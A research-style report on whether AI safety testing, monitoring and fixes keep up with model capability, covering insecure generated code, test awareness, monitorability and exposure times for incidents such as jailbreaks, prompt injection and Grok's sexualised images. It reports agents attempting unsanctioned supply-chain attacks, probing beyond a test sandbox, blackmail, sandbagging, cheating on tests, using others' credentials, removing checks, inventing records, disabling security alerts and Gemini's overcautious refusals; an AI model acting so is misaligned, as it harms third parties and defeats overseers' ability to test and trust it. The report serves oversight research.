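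Computer code is a good place to see the difference. A program can do its job and still have a hole that lets an attacker in. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models from seven families write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, without mentioning security. They ran each program against ordinary tests and against an attack, and calculated what they call the functionality-security gap:

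$$\text{gap} = P(\text{works}) - P(\text{works and is secure})$$

In every family, the newest model wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the oldest one did. The gap, which is the share of all programs that work but are insecure, also narrowed in every family, either when the researchers counted single attempts or when they gave a model 50 attempts at each task, but it never closed. On single attempts, the gap for the newest leading models ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

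Google's models show why the choice of measure matters. The figures for single attempts are below. The figures for security and for the older model's gap follow from the paper's other results.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 69% | 94% |
| Programs that work and are secure | About 38% | About 66% |
| Gap | About 31 points | 28 points |
| Insecure share of working programs | About 44% | About 30% |

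Google improved a lot on the second row but very little on the third, where the change was not statistically significant. The last row, which is probably the most useful to a programmer who throws away code that doesn't work, shows a moderate improvement. Much of the gain on the second row came from writing more code that works, the kind of gain Ren and colleagues warned about. OpenAI's progress was more specific to security. Its gap fell from about 30 points with GPT-4o to about 10 with GPT-5, then rose slightly to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

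An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues concluded that models were becoming "smarter, but not safer", although it found that the gap had narrowed for GPT and Claude. The only exception was Llama, which was also the only open-weight family in the study. Santos de Moura and colleagues included five other open-weight families, and the gap narrowed in all five.

Newer models did worse on some tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o's working programs never read past the end of the memory they were supposed to use, but some from OpenAI's newest models did. In another task, older models wrote code that searched for the user's text exactly as typed. Code from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek models treated the text as a search pattern with special symbols, which is more flexible but lets an attacker write a pattern that ties up the computer. Nearly every model of every generation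 failed to stop attackers from inserting false entries into a program's log.

If more capable models write more secure programs, their users are safer, even if the improvement comes only from capability. The link with capability matters more when the same capability also increases the danger. For example, a new model might comply with 5% of disguised requests for help with an attack, down from 10% for its predecessor. If each answer were four times as useful to the attacker, the expected harm would double even though the refusal score improved. None of these studies measures both how often models comply and how useful their answers are to attackers, so they can show that newer models comply less often but not that the total risk has fallen.

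### Agents that go beyond their instructions

All the tests so far concern how a model responds to requests, harmful or not. An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, and the latest evidence on this conflicts. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target relies on, such as shared software. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the simulated victims as volunteers and others who maintain free software.

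OpenAI, however, reports that in its own tests Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In the company's simulated programming work, serious flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra, Gooding writes. Astra also refuses disguised hacking requests far more reliably, and Gray Swan found that it seldom cheats.

Both results can be correct, because an agent has to be capable of an attack before it can carry one out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an older agent oversteps its limits in 4 of every 100 runs but has the skill to complete a supply-chain attack in only a tenth of those. It would carry out 0.4 attacks per 100 runs. If its successor oversteps in only 2 runs but has the skill in half of them, it would carry out one attack per 100 runs. Misconduct would have halved overall, but the most serious kind would be two and a half times as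 common. The results could also differ because the institute built situations that OpenAI's tests did not include, or because Astra's extra persistence leads it to try routes that Sol would not have tried.

On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI's models. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in an incident at the institute.

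## Do testing and monitoring keep up with new models?

The conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra may come partly from gaps in the tests, since no set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter. A developer that can't measure what a model can do, or how it behaves, can't tell whether any of its safeguards are strong enough. Tests also have to keep improving, because one that suited last year's models may reveal little about this year's.

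### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI tracks hacking ability with a time horizon, as METR does for programming. The institute gives models exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws, and measures the length of each exercise by the time a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is an estimate of how long the exercises can get before its success rate falls below 80%. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes.

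In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

The table applies both rates to a 16-minute horizon.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
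|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 45 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 94 minutes | About 9 hours |

At the faster rate, a team that wants its tests to stay ahead of the models for a year has to start with tasks nearly six times as long as models can do now. At the slower rate, tasks three times as long would have been enough.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in spring 2026, did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. In May, AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a steeper trend.

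These estimates are rough because experts timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the institute relied on expert guesses for the others. But the 4.7-month figure changes little if any one model before Mythos Preview is left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests on general programming tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The exercises run in self-contained set-ups, so the trend shows how fast skill is growing, not how much damage a model could do to a well-defended company.

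### Less time to test

In July 2026, some outside testers said they now got days with a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share a single connection to the model, and the developer limits how much they can use it.

A thorough test can use up such an allowance quickly. AISI has models attack two simulated company networks, with ten attempts on each and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so testing one model can take 2 billion tokens. If four teams equally shared a hypothetical limit of a million tokens a minute, one team would need about five and a half days to process that many tokens for these two networks alone.

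A hurried test is also likely to understate what a model can do. AISI found that models would probably still improve with more than 100 million tokens, and that the newest models gain the most from a larger token budget. Testers may also have only an early version of the model. After AISI reported on Mythos Preview, it received a later version that completed a simulated network no model had completed before. A tester with a few days' access to the first version would have missed this result.

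Governments have also had little time to assess new models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was delayed so that US officials could assess its capabilities, and that it launched publicly on 9 July. That was 13 days after the preview began, though officials may have had the model earlier.

Axios doesn't say how many testers lost time, so it isn't clear how widespread the problem is. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed it to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Much of this lag is in deployment, since a company can give testers another two weeks without new research. The rising cost of computing is harder to fix.

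### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when the strongest models all score near the top, so their scores no longer show which is better. The longest exercises in AISI's cyber suite are now saturated. Only six exercises in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

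At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 16-minute horizon would take about 26 months to reach 12 hours. Mythos Preview was solving these exercises within eight months of the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the 16-minute horizon. The comparison is loose, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time.

A tester can calculate a time horizon only if the model fails some tasks. If it fails none, its limit could be just beyond the longest task or far beyond it. Six tasks are also very few, since a model that could solve only 80% of tasks of that length would still have about a 26% chance of solving all six ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). The institute keeps its token limit partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol failed instead because the model cheated.

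Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running the test.

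Tests of capable models also need better containment. In one of AISI's cyber tests, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

When a model saturates a test, its developer can still assume the model needs safeguards and add them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 before establishing that they were necessary. But the test doesn't show how strong the safeguards have to be, because nobody knows how far the model's ability extends beyond what the test measures.

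### Models that recognise tests

Models have been able to tell tests from real use for some time. In a 2025 study by the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, nine models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests, came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. But the researchers had asked the models to look for tests, and the models guessed "test" too often.

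OpenAI found that as it trained o3 and newer models to solve problems, they reasoned more and more, without being prompted, about how someone might be grading or overseeing them. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games, probably because a model trained to pass checks scores better if it can work out what the checks are.

Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional executive far more often when it wrote that the situation was real. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

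OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse at respecting warnings in a test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their study, published on 3 November 2026 and described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), compared the test results with comparable situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave better when they think someone is testing them.

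The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, depending on the model. The purpose they attributed to the test mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting prompt injection, presumably because a model watching for planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it comes across.

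Hsu and Arnesen matched test runs to real cases only approximately, and they studied only six models. Still, their result means that a measured failure rate can be too high or too low, so a developer can't correct it just by adding a margin. The models also wrote that they were being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, so their suspicion may affect ordinary work too.

A model might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which Anthropic calls sandbagging. It might do this because someone told it to, or because it was trying to get released or avoid close monitoring. Anthropic described the risk in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

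More realistic tests, the obvious remedy, go out of date. In early December 2026 OpenAI wrote that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, so a setting that seemed realistic to one may look artificial to the next. The clues include invented data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. Models can detect even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tool replies are inconsistent, Infobae reports. Test designers therefore have to keep making their tests more realistic as well as more difficult.

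### Watching models at work

If tests before release can miss a problem, developers need to catch it while the model is running. Whether they can depends on the model's monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes this as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, governments, universities and non-profit groups to assess how oversight was likely to change. They expected its foundations to erode without intervention. While testing unreleased models, the institute then tracked the properties that make models monitorable. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of those properties are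 weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

These results are stronger evidence than a developer's own impression because the institute published its forecast before collecting them and doesn't sell the models. They show the direction of change but don't establish how many harmful actions a monitor would now miss.

GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, according to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*. OpenAI says it did not intend this, and disputes a report in The Information that a new technique for improving Astra's performance may also have made its reasoning less transparent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor over time. When a model writes less, monitors have less of the reasoning that helped them catch cheating in OpenAI's 2025 research, though the model isn't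 necessarily hiding anything.

Agents now produce more activity than people can realistically monitor without help from other AI systems, according to a researcher who examined the Hugging Face break-in. Those systems can make mistakes too, and they weren't switched on during the tests that led to the break-in. An agent can also disable a monitor by misunderstanding an instruction. Inside OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent interpreted this as covering security alerts and turned them off.

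AISI notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand little about how well they work. Part of the lag is therefore in the methods themselves, and developers can't close that part just by running more monitors.

### What outsiders can check

People outside the companies depend on what developers publish and when. In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its system card. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the safety group FAR.AI, notes that OpenAI rated the risk as "medium" and promised to publish the details later. OpenAI may well have finished its tests on time, but early users could not check them.

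The same analysis found that companies differed in which safety tests they reported. Tests without safeguards show what a model could do if someone got past its protections, and tests with safeguards show how well the protections work. OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only tests without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google had reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for its R1 model.

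Testing only a model's knowledge, or only its compliance with dangerous requests, can mislead. FAR.AI's researchers asked four models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

Companies were publishing far more by August 2026, when Abraham and Bucknall released their scores for nine of them, but companies still did not link the published results to the model in use.

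| What the companies did | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Published safety results in figures | 7 |
| Compared those results with earlier versions | 6 |
| Named the exact version they had tested | 1 |
| Let outsiders confirm that customers get that version | 0 |
| Allowed independent benchmarking in their terms | 3 |

Outsiders can't always tell which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's detailed system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers connect to dated versions with other names. The card doesn't match the tested models to those versions, so outsiders can't be sure they are repeating the tests on the same one. A single name can also cover many models. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months.

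Eight of the nine companies keep a public log of changes, but these logs mostly cover launches and prices. Only two companies point out changes that affect safety, so a new filter or system prompt may go unrecorded.

Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking outright. The other companies in this group forbid customers to use the service to build competing products, which could be read to cover independent tests. Researchers still publish plenty of tests of these companies' models, so the terms deter testing more than they prevent it.

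Abraham and Bucknall could see only public information, and one person did the scoring, though a colleague checked the evidence. Companies may keep better records internally or share them with governments. Still, the missing link is mostly a lag in deployment, because a method for providing it already exists. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, gives each version a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version hasn't changed.

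### More testing, less certainty

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct". They point to models that distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. When a developer decides that a remaining risk is acceptable, nobody has an established way to check that decision before release.

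Their evidence stops in December 2025, before AISI revised its doubling time and released its findings on monitorability. The assessment's first edition came out in January 2025, and by that October its leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had to publish an update. They explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

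Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the assessment, went further in *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview for Transformer. His expert judgement, which is not a measurement, was that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and he gave its help to hackers as an example.

Testing has also increased greatly since 2023. AISI, founded that year, studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. In June 2026 it released some of its testing software for others to use. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore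 can't judge whether the framework's tests are demanding enough.

Automation may help most with the shortage of testers' time. OpenAI now gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for faults in its models, and the agents can change their approach as they go. Infobae reports that the agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that were in their way, and inventing records without telling the user. A fixed set of questions would probably have missed some of these faults.

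Such discoveries show that testing still works well for finding faults, but it is getting worse at ruling them out. More money and computing allow longer tests and harder exercises, but they don't by themselves stop a model from recognising a test or make its reasoning easier to follow. Bengio and colleagues caution that the risk may still be high when testers find no problem, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety as testing periods get shorter.

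Some testers want testing to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a check just before public release comes too late, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

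## How long have fixes taken, and how far can the dates be trusted?

Earlier testing should shorten exposure time. Thirteen episodes since 2020 have dates good enough to show roughly how long exposure has lasted. The count starts when outsiders got access, except for OpenAI's escaped research agents, where it starts with the first known misbehaviour inside the company.

| Capability and start of use | First reported failure | First fix | Durable fix | Exposure time in days |
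|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 for customers, 11 June 2020 | Toxic text, September 2020 | 27 January 2022 | 14 March 2023, in ordinary use | 595 |
| GPT-3 in AI Dungeon, July 2020 | Sexual stories about children, 2020 | 26 April 2021 | Not established | About 285 |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Role-play jailbreaks, December 2022 | Winter 2022–23, no exact date | Still open | Unknown |
| Bing's chatbot, 7 February 2023 | Hostile replies, November 2022 (test version) | 17 February 2023 | Probably by early June 2023 | 10 |
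| ChatGPT plugins, 23 March 2023 | Image-link leak, March 2023 | December 2023 | Still open | About 270 |
| Inputs of 100,000 tokens, May 2023 | Many-shot jailbreaking, April 2024 | April 2024 | Still open | About 330 |
| Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22 August 2023 | Lost refusals, October 2023 | By August 2024, no exact date | Still open | At most about 365 |
| OpenAI's reasoning models, September 2024 | Cheating on tasks, March 2025 | August 2025 | Still open | About 330 |
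| GPT-4o update, 24 April 2025 | Flattery, April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | August 2025 | 3 |
| Comet, 9 July 2025 | Prompt injection, July 2025 | 27 July 2025 | Still open | 18 |
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | Prompt injection, October 2025 | December 2025 | Still open | About 60 |
| OpenAI's research agents, by 12 May 2026 | Forbidden internet access, May 2026 | 5 July 2026 | Still open | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Help with exploiting software flaws, June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Too early to say | 3 |

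Several of these dates are judgement calls. OpenAI made a retrained model the default in January 2022, but it had a content filter for GPT-3 well before then. The August 2025 fix for reasoning models is GPT-5, which misled users about its work less often, but misleading users is only related to cheating, not identical to it. A stricter or looser definition of a fix would move either figure by months.

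### First fixes

Eleven of the episodes have a first fix with a usable date. A standard way to summarise such times is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which gives the probability that something has not yet happened after a time $t$. *On the Prevalence, Evolution, and Impact of Code Smells* (2024) uses it to study how long signs of poor design last in computer programs. Here it estimates the probability that a failure still has no fix:

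$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

The $t_i$ are the days on which fixes arrived, $d_i$ is the number of fixes on day $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of episodes still without a fix just before that day. On day 3, two of eleven episodes got a fix, so $S$ falls to $1-2/11$, or 0.82. On day 10, one of the remaining nine got a fix, so $S$ falls to $0.82\times 8/9$, or 0.73.

| Day | Still waiting | Fixed that day | $S(t)$ |
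|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 8 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 54 | 7 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 6 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 270 | 5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 285 | 4 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 330 | 3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 595 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More than half of the eleven episodes with exact dates had a first fix by about day 60, and none of the rest had one until day 270. Including the other two episodes would make little difference. If OpenAI first patched ChatGPT's jailbreaks by the end of February 2023, the median for all thirteen is between 54 and 90 days.

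First fixes also seem to have become much faster. The median time is about 310 days for the six episodes that began before 2025 and 18 days for the five that began later. But this list was drawn up in December 2026, so it leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by then. If a model released in summer 2026 has a weakness that takes as long to discover as many-shot jailbreaking did, the weakness may not be known until 2027. Some of the speed-up will probably disappear once slow cases from 2025 and 2026 are added.

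### Durable fixes

Only three of the thirteen episodes have a plausible durable fix: the flattery after about 105 days, Bing's long conversations after about 115, and GPT-3's toxic text after 1,006. The median of those three, about 115 days, is a very poor estimate of how long fixes take because it leaves out the ten failures that have lasted longest or whose outcome is still unknown.

Statisticians call an unfinished case "censored". The role-play jailbreaks had gone 1,466 days without a durable fix by 5 December 2026. We don't know when one will come, but we do know it will have taken more than 1,466 days. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), which proposes using the same methods to predict when AI agents will fail, notes that such cases must not be discarded. The estimator uses the information they provide by keeping each one in $n_i$ for as long as it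 has been observed.

| Day | Still waiting and under observation | Fixed that day | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 13 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 115 | 12 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1,006 | 6 | 1 | 0.71 |

Between day 115 and day 1,006, five episodes drop out of the count without a fix because they began too recently to have reached day 1,006. Six remain when toxic text is fixed, so that fix multiplies $S$ by 5/6, and the curve stays at 0.71 from then on. This means about 70% of these failures would still lack a durable fix after nearly three years. The median time to a fix cannot be calculated because the curve never falls to 0.5.

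People documented these thirteen episodes because something had gone wrong, so they are far from a random sample. They can illustrate a pattern, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to establish a rate. Even with a random sample of thirteen, the usual formula would put an error of about 30 percentage points either way on that 70%.

The typical delay depends heavily on which releases are included. GPT-2, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra all had a relevant safeguard in place before general release. Adding these five to the eleven dated first fixes, with an exposure time of zero, means that half of the sixteen cases have a fix by day 10, compared with day 60 without them. Nobody has a complete list of capability jumps that would show which releases to include.

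### Failures that did not need a new ability

The dates are also little help in judging whether capability jumps caused the failures. GPT-4o's flattery came from a change in how OpenAI combined its rewards, and some complaints about AI Dungeon are older than GPT-3. Three more episodes, not in the table, help separate the effects of new abilities from those of other changes.

In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini app create images, including images of people. Before launch, it had adjusted the feature to avoid known faults of image generators, such as producing violent or sexual pictures, and to show a range of people when a request didn't specify who to show, as with "someone walking a dog". Users soon found that it also varied people's race in historical images where this was inaccurate. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reports that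 Google paused the tool on 22 February, about three weeks after launch.

Google explained what went wrong the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The adjustment had not allowed for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people. The model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests altogether. Google turned off images of people and kept the rest of the app running.

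Google brought back images of people with a newer model, Imagen 3, which it announced on 28 August, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). That was 188 days after the pause. Google's *New in Gemini* lists better test sets and deliberate attacks by testers among the improvements, and rules out realistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors. Early access was limited to paying customers, starting in English.

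Image generation was new to the app, but the worst error came from an adjustment meant to make it fairer. A less capable image generator with the same adjustment could have made the same mistake. This safeguard was ready on the first day, but proper testing of it came late.

In the second case, no one has identified a new ability. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users from an account on his social network, X. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some of them unprompted.

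xAI blamed a different change. By its account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. Staff noticed the replies the next morning and ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, Grok therefore produced more of it.

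xAI switched off the replies after 16 hours, removed the old instructions, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt. The exposure time is 16 hours if xAI has the cause right, and about four days if the weekend's instruction was already part of the problem. Outsiders could read the public instructions but not the code that xAI blamed, so they can't settle which it was.

### Grok's image editing

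The third case did follow a new feature. X launched photo editing with Grok on 29 December 2025, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. Users could post a picture of a real person and ask Grok to undress them, and Grok would publish the result. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made image of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

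They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, estimated that 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children. It also estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It based that figure on 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

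X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, although Nolan (2026) reports that Grok announced the restriction on 9 January. The exposure time is therefore 10 or 11 days. The restriction reduced the number of images but did not forbid harmful ones. On 14 January, X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users, according to DW. Neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website.

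Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and one another, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%), often after a warning that the person was vulnerable. Two weeks later, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). A difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten, and xAI would not say whether it had changed anything. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time, so Grok lagged behind these other developers' models.

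The starting date is also open to dispute, because the new feature made an existing problem much larger. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported the same kind of misuse on 6 May 2025. Grok began refusing such requests later that month, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, but that fix did not last. The restriction of January 2026 was therefore a second fix, and it came 247 days after Maiberg's report.

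Regulators have moved more slowly than the company. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) opened on 12 January and was still open at its October update. The European Union's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, when the European Commission had still not finished investigating Grok. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

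Failures can follow a new ability, a change in rewards, a clumsy safeguard or a few lines of instructions. To find out whether capability jumps are riskier than ordinary updates, someone would have to count both kinds, including those after which nothing went wrong.

### Failures without a date

An episode has to get through several stages before anyone can date it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six for public databases: people must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. Losses at each stage multiply. If, hypothetically, 80% of one kind of failure and 50% of another got through each stage, the database would hold about 26% of the first kind and less than 2% of the second. The first would look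 about 17 times as common even if the two were equally frequent. The framework predicts that sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers is much more likely to reach a database than, say, cases that governments suppress for national security.

A prevented failure doesn't reach the first stage because there is no incident to record. If the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 stopped a would-be attacker in 2025, the record would look the same as if nobody had needed them.

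Publicity can also shorten the measured times. Grok's images on X were public, which let journalists count them and put pressure on X, and X restricted the public account first. Nobody has a comparable count for the app and website, where users could keep making such images in private. A list of public episodes therefore overrepresents failures that companies had a strong reason to fix quickly.

Companies also supply many of the dates. OpenAI published a detailed account of how its agents reached Hugging Face, and xAI gave the hour of its faulty update, but OpenAI never said when it blocked particular ChatGPT jailbreaks. A company that discloses its early warnings can have a longer documented delay than one that keeps them private.

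### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near-harms. Volunteers submit reports, many of them news stories, and editors group those about the same event. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) uses a copy downloaded on 13 January 2025, which held 874 incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that also draws on the news. It has one entry titled *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and another, eleven days later, titled *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). These count as two incidents by entry but might count as one by failure, and a count of victims would be far larger.

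*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three such collections, warns that one product can generate many entries. It also says the collections are likely to miss harms that build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, because these harms seldom produce a single event to report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that technical incidents without an obvious victim rarely make the news, and that entries can take weeks or months to appear.

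A rising total can have several causes. If $U$ is the amount of use, $f$ the number of failures per use and $q$ the share of failures that reach the database, then the number of incidents is

$$I = U\,f\,q$$

If use triples and journalists become twice as likely to report a failure, the number of reported incidents rises sixfold even though the systems are no less safe. It would still triple if the failure rate had halved. Use tends to grow as models become more capable, so a graph of reported incidents against capability would slope upwards in either case.

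Dividing incident counts by use helps only if the share of incidents reported stays constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combines several sources into an index of incidents and finds a decline relative to use. It suggests that journalists may increasingly ignore routine failures, which would exaggerate the decline, and that AI companies have got better at detecting misuse, which would hide part of the decline. Incident counts are also hard to compare between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Google's owner, Alphabet. But media coverage favours large English-speaking companies, and OpenAI has a very large number of users, so the count doesn't show that its models fail more often.

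The databases are even less useful for dating fixes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found 48 incidents with an official response from the party allegedly responsible. Editors only began tagging responses in 2023, and a response may acknowledge the incident without describing a fix. Mandatory reports could be more useful for this purpose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to a draft European code that would require developers to tell authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and its root cause, as far as they can reconstruct them. But researchers can use the dates in those reports only if somebody publishes them.

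### How quickly ordinary software gets fixed

Security flaws in ordinary software offer a comparison, because researchers have tracked them for decades. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to software makers and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. For outside reports of flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the median was 36 to 45 days in 2026.

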